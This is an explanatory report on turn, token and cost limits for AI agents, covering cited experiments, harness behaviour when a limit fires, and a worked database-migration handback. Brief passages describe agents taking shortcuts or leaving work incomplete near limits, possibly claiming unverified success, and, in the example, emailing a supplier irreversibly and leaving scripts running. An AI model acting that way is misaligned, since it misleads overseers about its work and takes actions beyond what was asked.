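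Compared with always using the large model, this reduced computing from 2,585 GPU-hours to 2,160, or by 16.4%. On easy tasks the reduction was 33.5%. The resolve rate, the share of tasks completed correctly, rose from 71.2% to 73.4%. The average task took 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6, so the arrangement suits work that nobody is waiting for.

However, the results don't support a short timeout. Very short timeouts stopped the small model on tasks it would have solved. The largest saving came with a timeout of 120 minutes, which was the longest Zhou and colleagues tested and already the limit on every recorded run. The saving seems to come mainly from a cheap first try and a reliable check on the result, rather than from cutting off the small model early. In the simulation, the benchmark's own tests provided that check. A company fixing a new bug often has no such tests until somebody writes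 them.

### Budgets estimated from past runs

Many developers cannot put a dollar value on a success. A simpler method is to set the cap at a percentile of past run lengths. Gao and Peng tried the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of their unlimited runs. Capping runs at the 75th percentile cut costs by 24–68% with little effect on the number of tasks solved.

A percentile has to come from runs of the same model that will do the work. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the 25th percentile was 44 turns, while for Gemini 2.5 Pro the 75th percentile was 44.5. A cap of 44 would stop about three quarters of Claude's runs and a quarter of Gemini's. A developer who switches models and keeps the old limit may end up stopping far more or far fewer runs without noticing. A percentile also doesn't account for the stakes, so a spelling correction and an urgent security fix get the same limit.

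Another method is to decide how many successful runs you are willing to lose. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that reads a model's internal activity during the first rounds and stops runs that look likely to fail. The detector is calibrated to keep a chosen share, such as 90%, of the runs that would have succeeded. The same idea works for a plain turn limit. In the invented records, a cap of 30 keeps 56 of the 60 successes, or 93%, while a cap of 20 keeps 80%.

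To protect against attackers, Chen and colleagues give each subtask one token allowance. They estimate it in four steps, using only past runs that finished and passed a check:

1. For each past subtask, they calculate the smallest allowance that would have let it finish. This is often more than the tokens it used, because the host sets aside the most that a call could consume before making it. Suppose three calls used 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens, and the host had to set aside 20,000 for the last one. The subtask used 36,000 tokens but needed an allowance of 42,000.
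2. They take the most demanding subtask from each past task and choose a percentile of those figures.
3. They add a margin based on how far other tasks exceeded estimates made without them.
4. When a new subtask is about to start, the host takes the larger of this estimate and the size of the first call, and adds a safety percentage.

Setting tokens aside before each call also prevents the overshoot that happens when a harness counts usage only after each response. If the remaining budget cannot cover a subtask's allowance, the host refuses to start the subtask instead of quietly reducing its allowance. Runs that stopped partway show only the minimum a subtask needs, so they do not count as evidence of the full amount.

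Budgets of this kind can have little effect on ordinary work. On customer-service and similar tasks without an attacker, agents built on a Qwen model succeeded 76% of the time with or without the budgets. With a DeepSeek model, the rate was 86% with them and 83% without. Overall token use changed by less than 2%. Success changed more in individual areas of work, falling by as much as five percentage points in some and rising by as much as ten in others. Chen and colleagues also had to fit a separate estimate for each model in each area, so a company with few past runs would struggle to copy the method.

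### Why the decision should come first

The user or the model could instead apply the stopping rule during the run by estimating at each point how much work remains, but both tend to do this badly.

Bai and colleagues asked their eight models to inspect each task and predict how many tokens it would take. The predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model tended to underestimate. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed complete recorded runs turn by turn and asked the same model how much more budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. Each of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, underestimated more often than it overestimated in all four settings. On runs that ended in failure, models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Later models may do better, but a developer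 should check before relying on an agent's own forecast.

People's impressions of a task's difficulty are a weak guide to its token use too. In the data from Bai and colleagues, 6.7% of the tasks that experts expected to take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Records of past runs are a better basis for the number than a quick look at the task.

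Once a run is under way, the money already spent also influences the person deciding, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports an experiment that randomly gave some buyers of theater season tickets a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although all the tickets were equally good. A user who has spent $6 on a half-finished fix faces a similar pull. In the invented example, the next block earns $1.36 and costs $2, no matter how much the user has already spent.

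Economists have studied a related problem, in which a "principal" lets a better-informed party make a decision, knowing that party's preferences are biased. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) treats the principal's task as choosing which options to allow. In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek show that when the two parties' preferences are similar enough, the best rule is a simple range within which the other party chooses freely. If that party always wants to spend too much, the range amounts to a cap.

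For example, suppose a task is equally likely to need any number of turns from 0 to 100, and an agent that knows the true number always takes 20 more. Suppose also that the harm from taking too many or too few turns grows with the square of the error.

- If the company sets no limit, every run is 20 turns too long, and the average harm is 400.
- If it gives every task exactly 50 turns, it wastes the agent's knowledge, and the average harm is 833.
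- If it sets a cap of 80 and leaves the agent free below it, the average harm is 293, the lowest that any cap achieves.

The cap affects tasks that need more than 60 turns, and those tasks need 80 turns on average. The best cap is therefore close to the average number of turns needed by the runs that reach it.

The comparison with language models is loose. These economic results assume that whoever chooses knows what the task requires, but models forecast their own needs poorly, which weakens the case for giving them much discretion. The results also assume a steady bias towards spending too much. There is some evidence of this, since Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the tasks that all eight failed than on those that all eight solved. The gap was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. The results also assume that the principal sticks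 to the rule, which is hard for a user whose fix is half finished.

### Limits that a person can extend

The strongest objection to a fixed number is that it ignores information that arrives during the run. At turn 30, a fixed cap treats an agent that has found the bug and only needs to test its fix the same as one that is rereading the same files for the fifth time.

Forecasts improve as a run goes on. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on records of past runs to predict how many tokens a run would use. Before a run started, the program's predictions were on average slightly worse than those of the best competing method. After the model's calls began to finish, the program's errors in predicting the rest of the run were 27.8% smaller. When they replayed 288 coding runs under several budgets, stopping runs according to these updated forecasts used 21.3%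 fewer tokens than fixed budgets, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. The replay did not check whether those runs had solved their tasks.

Other programs also try to end hopeless runs early:

- *GainCtrl* (2026) predicts how much further attempts will improve on the best result so far. It generally used fewer tokens for the same quality, but it needs complete past runs to learn from and may need adjusting for each new kind of work.
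- *EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier tasks. With GPT-5 mini, it cut the costs of three coding agents by 19%, 28% and 55%, and none of them solved fewer tasks.
- Lin and colleagues simply stopped a run when the model declared its task impossible. This saved 28–64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

All of these methods can work automatically inside a hard limit, because ending a run early never breaks the limit. A person should decide whether to extend a run past it.

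Under a staged limit, the harness stops the run at a fairly low number of turns, and a person who has seen the work may grant a fixed extension. Gao and Peng tested an automatic version, which started runs at the 25th percentile and extended them once, to the 50th, if they had not finished. Runs with staged limits cost 12–24% less than runs with fixed ones. But every unfinished run received the extension, so the real limit was always the 50th percentile. The difference was in how many turns the agent appeared to have left, so we can learn little from the saving about whether a person should decide.

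A person's judgment can help if it separates promising runs from hopeless ones. In the invented example, 44 runs are unfinished at turn 30, and three of them would succeed by turn 40. Extending all 44 costs $88 and earns $60. If somebody reading the work can pick out ten that include those three, extending only the ten costs $20 and earns the same $60. But reading all 44 at $15 each costs $660, so staging pays only if somebody would have read the stopped runs anyway.

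Sunk costs can still sway the person who grants extensions, so the size and number of extensions should also be fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues do this in software. They reserve a fixed share of the total budget for interrupted subtasks, and the host limits the number of recovery attempts. After repeated failures of the same kind, the host allows another attempt only if there is new evidence or a confirmed reason to think that retrying is safe. Under attack, agents with this reserve completed 55–64% of their tasks, compared with 21–31% without it, and used less than 40% of the reserve. A person could follow the same rule and extend a run only for a reason that did not exist when the run reached its limit, such as a missing password that has since turned up. The invented company might allow 30 turns and one extension of ten, and drop any run still unfinished after that.

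## How limits change an agent's results, and whether to announce them

A hard limit cuts off runs that would have continued. If the agent knows about the limit, it may also work differently from the first turn, for better or worse. Researchers usually can't separate these two effects using records of past runs, so they have to keep the limit fixed and vary only what the agent knows about it.

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in an experiment with 5,835 runs. They also included a placebo, an extra sentence unrelated to the budget.

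### An experiment with a placebo

Each task was a short Python program with a bug. On every turn the model sent back a complete corrected program, and the harness ran hidden tests on it and returned the number that passed. The main model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, which anyone can download and run. The main test used 136 tasks, with four runs per task in each condition.

The researchers limited tokens, counting everything the model read or wrote. They estimated the cost of one attempt and set caps at one, two and four times that amount. At the two-attempt cap of 1,532 tokens, they compared five conditions:

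| Condition | Cap enforced | Sentence added to the instructions | Resolve rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | No | States the budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Silent cap | Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Placebo | Yes | Unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Announced cap | Yes | States the budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

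The runs without a cap still had a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, which the model did not know about.

The silent cap cut the tokens used per solved task by more than 90%, but it also lowered the resolve rate by 20 percentage points. Without the cap, the 544 runs solved 109 more tasks and used about 5.1 million more tokens, or roughly 47,000 for each additional success. Those 47,000 tokens cost less than six cents even at $1.20 per million, the price of output from the DeepSeek model in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Allowing more attempts is therefore worthwhile for anyone who values a bug fix at more than that.

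A looser cap would probably keep much of the saving. A quarter of the uncapped runs reached the 40,000-token ceiling and must have used more than half of that condition's tokens. Most successful runs used far fewer. On a second set of 18 tasks, the resolve rate rose from 63.0% with one attempt to 70.8% with two and 82.4% with four.

Announcing the cap raised the resolve rate by 4.4 points over a silent cap, but the experiment gives no reason to credit that gain to the information in the announcement. A placebo message, which said only that the task was one of a batch of automated program-repair evaluations, raised the rate by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, the researchers would have concluded that agents use a budget better when they know about it, and developers would have had a reason to announce the cap.

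The announced cap did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 0.7 points better. This rules out a benefit of 10 points, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest difference that mattered. At the one-attempt cap, the announcement did 4.2 points worse than the placebo, with an interval that just excludes zero. This may indicate a small harm, but it was one of several comparisons and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

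Other ways of telling the model about its token budget did no better. Showing the remaining tokens on every turn gave 58.0%, against 58.7% for showing an unrelated line instead. Adding advice to plan the work gave 56.5%, and a warning that the run would end as soon as the budget ran out gave 54.3%. These variants had only 138 runs each, so differences of a few points mean little.

Nobody knows why the unrelated sentence helped. Nabi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that adding any sentence changes what the model writes. But they tested only one placebo, and its mention of an evaluation may have affected the model. If so, comparing the announcement with the placebo could understate the announcement's effect by as much as 7.2 points, the placebo's gain over adding no sentence.

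The experiment also left the agent little to decide. The harness blocked another call unless the remaining budget covered rereading the conversation and a reply of 512 tokens. If the first attempt used 500 tokens, the second needed another 500 for rereading plus the 512, for a total of 1,512, which barely fits under the cap. A longer first attempt ruled out a second. Capped runs averaged only about 600 tokens in total, so many probably had a single attempt. An agent with one attempt can't use fewer tokens on one part of the work to leave more for another.

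The researchers had planned to run the main test with a frontier model on bugs in full-size projects, but they didn't have the money. They also tried a smaller model, Qwen3 4B, which solved 11% of its tasks without a cap and none with one, so its results gave no information about the effect of announcing the cap. The finding was shown only for short repairs by one modest model, and longer tasks need separate evidence.

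### Showing an agent its remaining tool calls

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion with longer tasks and limits on tool calls. After every tool result, their harness adds a short text, the Budget Tracker, with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The opening instructions also include rules for using the budget. With at least 70% left, the agent should run three to five searches at once and open two or three promising pages. With 10–30% left, it should run one focused search and open at most one page.

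The researchers first tested web research on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% correctly with the tracker and a limit of 10 calls per tool, and 12.6% without the tracker and with a limit of 100.

That comparison overstates the tracker's effect. The agent with a limit of 100 calls averaged only 14 searches and never ran out, because it stopped when it judged that it had an answer or was stuck. The tracked agent averaged 8.5 searches, about 40% fewer, and cost 31% less. With the same limit of 10 calls, the untracked agent answered 10.3% of questions correctly and cost 5.2 cents per question, compared with 6.8 cents for the tracked one.

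The coding results are more impressive. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a limit on total tool calls.

| Limit on tool calls | Resolve rate without the tracker | Resolve rate with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | not tested |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

At a limit of 50, the tracker added 18.6 points, or 93 solved tasks, while the agents made almost the same number of tool calls (45.7 against 46.0 on average). This gain was slightly larger than that from ten extra calls.

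Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, ran into a similar problem while setting up their study. Their agents had up to 120 commands for each request, and tended to use them all exploring and submit nothing unless the harness reported the number of commands used. The paper mentions this only in describing the setup, and gives no figures or comparison group. But Ma and colleagues used the same harness as the SWE-bench experiment, mini-SWE-agent, and their agents had to submit their work with an explicit command, which an agent can easily leave too late if it doesn't know how close it is to the limit.

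### Why the results disagree

Nabi and colleagues suggest one explanation, that an agent can count its tool calls but has no reliable way to track its tokens. However, the countdown did not help, even though it removed the need to keep track. An exact token balance may still be hard to use, because the agent has to guess how many tokens its next attempt will use, whereas a tool call always counts as one.

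Other evidence suggests that it isn't enough for a limit to be countable. In *CYPHERTURN* (2026), a benchmark from Peking University and Baidu, agents answer a series of linked questions by querying a database, with a limit on the total number of actions. In one variant, the harness told the agent how many questions were coming, how many actions to aim for on each and how much budget to keep in reserve. Seven of the ten frontier models did worse with this information. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 40.0% to 45.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 43.3% to 36.4%. According to the researchers, the extra planning information disrupted a strategy that had been working for Gemini.

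Given Ma and colleagues' experience, a better explanation is that announcing the limit helps agents avoid losing their work. In the short repair tasks, the harness tested a complete program on every turn, so an unexpected cutoff could destroy little work. In a large codebase, an agent can spend 50 calls reading files and finish with nothing to test.

The SWE-bench figures fit this. The tracker's gain was 18.6 points at a limit of 50 and 7.0 points at a limit of 70, where fewer runs would have hit it. If the gain came only from adding text to the conversation, it should have been about the same at both limits.

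But some of the tracker's benefit must have another source. On a set of customer-service tasks, the limit hardly mattered to untracked agents, which averaged fewer than seven calls and succeeded 59.0% of the time with a limit of either 30 or 50. Yet with the tracker and a limit of 50, the success rate was 63.2%. The increase may have come from the tracker's advice on using calls, the added text, or chance. Liu and colleagues did not test a placebo, so their results don't show which.

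The models also differ, and stronger ones may follow instructions about a budget better. Lin and colleagues, who tested models' forecasts of their own spending, found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's general strength and its awareness of its budget, so switching to a stronger model doesn't guarantee that the announcement will start to work.

Among other follow-ups, Nabi and colleagues propose repeating their five conditions on full-size software projects and replacing the token limit with a limit on rounds. An experiment that could settle the disagreement would combine these two. It would run mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 50 tool calls, and after each tool result the harness would add one of the following:

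- nothing
- an unrelated line of similar length
- the number of calls remaining
- the spending advice without the number
- both the number and the advice

The researchers would run each version twice. In one run, the harness would discard anything the agent had not submitted, and in the other it would test whatever changes the agent had made so far. If the number leads to better results than the unrelated line only when the harness discards unsubmitted work, a developer could get the same benefit by saving the work automatically. If it leads to better results in both cases, the agent is planning better. With 500 tasks, an effect close to 18.6 points would be hard to miss, since Nabi and colleagues had a margin of error of about 3.5 points with 136 tasks.

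Until someone tests this, announcing a limit on tool calls seems worthwhile when the agent has to submit something before the end. The announcement adds only one line per turn, and the largest measured gains occurred in that situation. There is less reason to announce a token limit on short tasks. In both cases, developers who test an announcement on their own tasks should compare it with an unrelated line of text.

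The unit in which a limit is announced also matters, because the agent may try to use fewer of those units. When the budget counts steps, *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) prompts its agent to batch several calls to outside software into one block of code, because the block counts as one step. When the budget counts the calls themselves, the prompt includes a note that batching does not reduce the count. Announcing a turn limit can therefore lead an agent to do more on each turn. That may improve the work, but it makes the limit a weaker check on how much the agent does.

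### What a larger budget buys

A larger budget helps most when runs are reaching the old limit. *CYPHERTURN* shows this by giving its agents budgets that averaged three, five or ten actions per question. The budget was pooled across the whole conversation, so a session of eight questions came with 24, 40 or 80 actions. An action could be running a query, inspecting the structure of the database, searching for a value or asking the user something. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

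| Model | 3 actions per question | 5 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.2% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.2% | 42.9% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.1% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| ERNIE 5.0 | 29.5% | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 20.3% | 26.1% |

The top three models used about two actions per question whatever the budget, and they almost never ran out of actions, even at the smallest budget. Llama, a small model, ran out in 85% of its sessions, and its score nearly doubled when it was allowed more. ERNIE ran out in 70%, and its score rose by a few points.

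The researchers also tested whether the strong models used fewer actions than allowed only because the instructions told them to be efficient. They replaced that instruction with encouragement to use the full budget of ten actions per question. Accuracy fell for six of the seven models with valid results, because the extra actions were mostly repeated attempts and unfocused searches.

More actions did not fix what was going wrong. Each question builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake spoils the questions that follow. When the researchers supplied the correct history, Claude answered 64.7% of questions correctly with three actions each. An agent that hasn't noticed which earlier answer was wrong will not find out by rerunning its latest query. Answers with the wrong column names count as wrong, but this strict scoring applies at every budget, so it doesn't explain why the scores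 in the table stay flat.

On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, untracked agents improved from 36.8% to 63.0% when the limit rose from 50 calls to 70. Many of them had been close to the limit of 50. Before raising a limit, a developer can count how many runs end at it. If almost none do, a higher limit will probably change nothing.

An agent can use a larger budget well if it has something useful to do with it. Liu and colleagues built a second system, BATS, around the tracker. When the agent proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with each condition in the question. The step then decides whether to accept the answer, keep following the current lead or start on a different one, depending partly on the remaining budget. The agent uses the rest of the budget for new attempts, and a model picks the best of the accepted answers.

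With 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, against 12.6% for the plain agent with the same limit. It also made 87 searches per question instead of 14 and cost about $1.10 instead of 10 cents, so each additional correct answer cost roughly $8. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of an answer. BATS does seem to be a better use of money than rerunning the plain agent. On a set of Chinese-language questions, it reached about 37% for 23 cents a question by stopping at the first answer that passed the check. Running the plain agent repeatedly and taking a majority vote cost more than 50 cents a question for a similar result.

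### Counting a limit after the run

Researchers can estimate the effect of a tighter limit without new runs by counting finished runs that went over it as failures. Wang, Wang and Nie (2026) did this in *TESTEVO-BENCH* with agents that write and update tests for changed Java code. Each agent had a target budget of $3 per task. In the test-writing part, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 produced a successful test for 70.6% of the methods. That fell to 44.2% under a simulated limit of $1 and to 21.6% under one of 50 cents.

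A $1 limit lowered the score of Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 71.3% to 69.8%, because the agent's average run cost 33 cents, compared with 88 cents for Claude Code. The same dollar limit can restrict one agent and barely affect another that does equally good work.

None of these agents ran under a $1 cap, so Claude Code's result with one would differ from 44.2%. Suppose a run wrote a working test for 80 cents and then spent another 40 cents checking it. The 44.2% figure counts that run as a failure because it cost more than $1 in total. Under a real cap, the harness would stop the run at about $1, when the test was already in the file. If the agent doesn't know about the cap and the harness keeps its work, the first dollar of each run should go the same way on average, so 44.2% is close to the lowest result to expect.

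An agent that knew about the cap might do better still by writing the test earlier and checking less, or it might do worse by rushing tasks it would have finished comfortably for 90 cents. Counting afterwards can't reveal either change. The SWE-bench results with the Budget Tracker suggest the difference can be large, since the same limit of 50 calls gave 36.8% in one case and 55.4% in the other.

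The same caution applies to any cap that a company estimates from records of past runs. The estimate describes an agent that doesn't know about the cap and loses its unfinished work. A tight cap is worth testing on a sample of tasks before the company adopts it.

### Behavior close to a limit

When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found that the model changed its behavior as it neared the limit of its context window, the most text it can take in at once. The model began summarizing its progress and making quicker decisions to finish the task. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even with plenty of room left, because it underestimated how much remained. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

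According to Fortune (2025), Cognition also found that the model always underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave very precise figures for its wrong estimates. The company got around the problem by turning on a version with a one-million-token window and letting the model use only 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved as if it had ample room, and the shortcuts stopped. But nothing prompts an agent to finish before the real cutoff if its apparent limit is 800,000 tokens higher, so the harness has to save its work.

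Cognition observed only one model and didn't publish how often it rushed. *Lost in Context*, a more systematic paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that models often have the skills for a long task but give up early because they misjudge how much time and effort it will take. It also reports that models can learn other strategies and work on long problems without giving up early. Lin and colleagues found that training can make a model more aware of its budget. The tendency to rush may therefore depend on how a model was trained, and it could disappear or return with a new version.

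In one condition of the placebo experiment, the harness stated a budget of 1,532 tokens but did not enforce it, so the budget would have seemed nearly used up after one or two attempts. The model solved 76.5% of tasks, against 73.5% without the stated budget, and used about 8% fewer tokens per run. These figures show no sign of harmful rushing, though a small model fixing short programs may have had little opportunity to take shortcuts.

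It is harder to say whether agents near a limit falsely claim success. The budget experiments score the work with hidden tests or known answers but don't compare the scores with what the agent claims. If an agent reported a fix it had never tested and the fix didn't work, the results would show only a failed task.

A system's design can also make an unfinished task look finished. Under Budget Tracker's instructions, an agent that is out of calls and still unsure should answer "None" rather than guess. BATS instead returns the last answer the agent proposed if the budget runs out before any answer has passed the checking step. This is sensible on a benchmark, where a wrong guess scores no worse than a blank. But a person may act on the answer if it comes without a note that it failed the check or was never checked.

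## What happens when a limit fires

A hypothetical online shop wants to link every past order to a customer account, and its developers give the job to an agent with a limit of 30 turns. The job is a database migration, which changes a database's structure and converts the data already in it. Working on a test copy, the agent has to add an account number column to a table of 240,000 orders, fill it in by matching email addresses, and make it compulsory. It also has to update three code files that create orders.

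238,700 orders have an account number by turn 30. Guests without accounts placed the other 1,300, so the database rejects the last step, and three versions of the agent's matching script have failed with the same error. The agent has updated two of the three code files. On turn 12 it emailed the supplier of the shop's warehouse software to announce the change. On turn 30 it starts a fourth version of the script in the background, and the limit fires.

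### How the run can end

In the Claude Agent SDK, the run ends with a result labelled `error_max_turns` and no final answer. The result includes the number of turns, the cost and a session ID, which identifies the saved conversation. A field called `stop_reason` shows whether the model's last message was a request for a tool or a finished reply. If the shop's program launched the agent with a single call, the SDK then raises an error, and a program that doesn't catch it can crash before it stores the session ID.

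The OpenAI Agents SDK also raises an error when a run reaches its turn limit, and the agent's work can seem to vanish. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that they couldn't retrieve the last tool result and got the same error after allowing one more round. The result may still be in the record that the SDK collects when an error occurs, but the calling program has to look for it. OpenAI's *Exceptions* says this record contains the original input, the model's responses and the new items from the run. In Google's Genkit framework, a failed run returns a reason and an error, and the framework keeps the completed rounds of tool calls, according to *Agent error handling*.

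A harness can also submit whatever the agent has produced. In *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), the coding agent had a budget of $4 per task. When a run exceeded it, the harness submitted the existing edits.

| Model, on the full SWE-bench | Correct, when the agent submitted | Correct, when the harness submitted | Out of budget with nothing to submit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 266 of 1,589 (16.7%) | 20 of 630 (3.2%) | 48 |
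| Claude 3 Opus | 206 of 882 (23.4%) | 35 of 1,048 (3.3%) | 73 |

Tasks that exhaust a budget are usually harder, so the gap doesn't prove that the cutoff made the patches worse. But such a patch is worth little unless somebody can test it cheaply. If a person spent $15 of time reviewing each of GPT-4 Turbo's 630 patches, each correct patch would cost about $470 to find. With good automatic tests, finding all 20 correct patches would cost almost nothing. Current models may do better than these old ones, but their patches would still need testing. In the shop's case, automatic submission would deliver code in which two files fill in the new column and the third leaves it empty.

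The OpenAI kit also lets a developer replace the error with a prepared message. Its `max_turns` error handler runs when the limit fires and returns a final output. OpenAI's sample returns "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." A setting keeps this text out of the conversation history, so the model won't later read it as its own answer. The message is accurate, but the developer wrote it before the run, so it can't mention the guest orders or the email. A better handler would write the message using the data about the run that the kit passes to it, which the sample doesn't use. A prepared message can also make a stopped run look like a success, because the calling program receives an ordinary final output. If the shop's software starts the next job whenever a run ends without an error, it would start one here.

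nirgi, the developer who asked what LangGraph's recursion limit counts, wanted to stop the agent before that limit raised an error, because the error seemed to discard the agent's partial response. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* gives a way to do this. The program reads a value called `remaining_steps` and ends the run when two or fewer steps are left, because another action would take at least two. The caller then gets the last saved data, though without an explanation of it. The check is of little use with a very high limit. Recent versions allow 10,007 super-steps by default, according to LangChain's *Graph API*, so a looping agent would run for thousands of steps before returning anything.

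A harness can get an explanation by reserving the last turn for a report. *Agents*, the manual for another coding agent, OpenCode, describes a final step on which the harness removes the agent's tools and asks the model for a text summary. Codex does something similar for token budgets. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that on the final turn the harness adds a prompt with the budget figures, and the model summarizes progress and remaining work instead of attempting new changes. OpenCode's method is more dependable, since a model without tools can't start a fifth script. Either way, the report takes one turn, so the shop's agent would have 29 turns for the migration.

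The final turn needs its own limit. ConnectOnion's *The tool finished but the turn did not* describes a test in which Claude Code finished a project correctly and returned control to the agent that had called it. That agent's next request to its model never returned, so the run could not end. The developers put a time limit on the request, with one retry and then an explicit error.

The harness can also pause the run and save it to continue later. OpenAI treats a request for approval as an expected pause, but exceeding the turn limit as a failure. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that when a run pauses for approval, the application receives the pending requests and a saved state instead of a final answer. The application can store that state and later continue the same run, with the turn count intact. Developers who want a turn limit to work the same way have to arrange it themselves.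 This is fairly easy with Anthropic's kit, which saves the conversation automatically. The developer catches the error, keeps the session ID and, if a person agrees, resumes with a higher limit.

### What the run leaves behind

Ending the loop stops only the model. The shop is left with two edited files and a partly filled column, a supplier has received an email, and a script may still be changing the database.

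Anthropic says a saved session preserves the conversation but not the files. If a developer fixes the third code file overnight and resumes the session in the morning, the conversation still contains the old version, and the agent may overwrite the fix unless somebody tells it to read the file again. The session also stays on the machine that created it unless the developer copies it or uses shared storage. To move work between machines, Anthropic suggests passing the important results and file changes to a new session, which is often more robust than moving the transcript.

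A harness can work out roughly how far a run got from its log. *SWE-smith* (2025), a method for producing training data for coding agents, includes a program that does this for runs that a step or cost limit cut off:

- If the agent changed no source file and ran no tests, it was still looking for the faulty code.
- If it ran tests but changed nothing, it was trying to reproduce the bug.
- If it changed source files, the program compares them with the files in the known correct fix, to see whether the agent was working in the right place.

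A company has no known fix to compare with, but its harness can still distinguish the first two cases from the third. This helps the person who takes over, because a run with no edits leaves no code to clean up.

Tools may still be running when the limit fires. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent*, from the documentation of another developer kit, describes a harness that checks its limits at the start of each pass through the loop. Any tools the model has already requested finish first, which leaves the conversation in a state the agent can continue from. This protects the record only for tools that the loop waits for. The shop's fourth script runs in the background, so the command that launched it returned at once and the harness counts the call as complete.

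Subagents can also keep running after the loop ends. In OpenCode they always run in the background, so an agent may reach its last step while its subagents are still working. A harness should keep a list of everything a run has started, and either stop each item or name it in the handback.

### Rolling back, keeping work separate and stopping at safe points

Developers can limit the mess in several ways, none of which can recall the email.

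| Method | Effect on the shop's migration | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back when the limit fires | Restores the code files and reloads the test database from a backup | Throws away 238,700 finished matches and the evidence of what went wrong |
| Keep the work separate | Leaves the edits on their own branch and the data in the test copy | Somebody has to merge or delete the work later |
| Stop only at a safe point | Lets the running script finish, then records its result | A script that hangs delays the stop |

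For code, Anthropic's kit has file checkpointing, which takes snapshots of files and can undo the agent's changes to them. In a database, a program can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. If the fourth script runs inside a transaction, the harness can stop it halfway without leaving half-converted orders. For an email or a payment, the nearest thing to a rollback is a second action, such as a correction or a refund.

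Keeping the work separate is usually the best default, because a person can then inspect it before deciding whether to keep it. A branch keeps code changes apart from the main version until somebody merges them, and the test copy keeps data changes apart from the original. Forking a session in Anthropic's kit copies only the conversation history, so two agents working in the same directory still edit the same files. Two attempts at the migration therefore need two directories and two copies of the database.

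An agent that stops at a safe point first waits until no action is half done. That wait could last forever, so some harnesses add a deadline. In CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a developer can request a stop at the next safe point and set a timeout, which is five seconds in the example. If the timeout expires first, the harness immediately cancels the agent and any subagents nested inside it. Five seconds would suit a chat assistant, but a script that converts 240,000 orders may need minutes, and a developer who cuts it off sooner should make sure it uses a transaction.

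Safe points also determine what happens when a run resumes. LangGraph can save progress between super-steps, but not partway through a node. After an interruption, it reruns the interrupted node from the start, repeating any action the node had already taken outside the program. If the shop had put the email and the script in one node, a resumed run could email the supplier twice. LangChain recommends designing nodes so that repeating them is harmless. A node can check whether an action has already happened, or attach an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request and ignore it.

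### What to put in the handback

A handback should let somebody who hasn't followed the run decide what happens next. It needs the goal, what the agent did and whether anyone checked it, what failed, which limit fired, what nobody can undo, and the available choices. For the shop's migration, it might read:

> Someone needs to decide what the new account column should contain for 1,300 orders that have no matching account. The run stopped because it reached its limit of 30 turns, after using 41 minutes and $4.10 of its $10 budget. Its goal was to link all 240,000 past orders to customer accounts, make the link compulsory and update the three code files that create orders. In the test database, 238,700 orders now have an account number, and the harness compared all of them with the customer table and found no mismatches. Two of the three code files use the new column, but nobody has run the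 tests since the edits. The database refused to make the column compulsory on turns 19, 24 and 28, with the same error each time. The agent's explanation, which nobody has confirmed, is that guests placed the unmatched orders. Nothing is still running; the harness stopped a fourth matching script, and the database discarded its changes. On turn 12 the agent emailed the warehouse software supplier to say that the new column would be live on Monday, and this cannot be undone. You can allow ten more turns for about $1.75, though the last three attempts failed in the same way. You can also decide how to treat guest orders and start a new run from the saved branch and database, or finish the work by hand using the branch, the database copy and the log of the failing command. If you abandon the work, you would need to delete the branch, reload the test database and send the supplier a correction.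 If nobody answers by Friday at 17:00, the run stays stopped and 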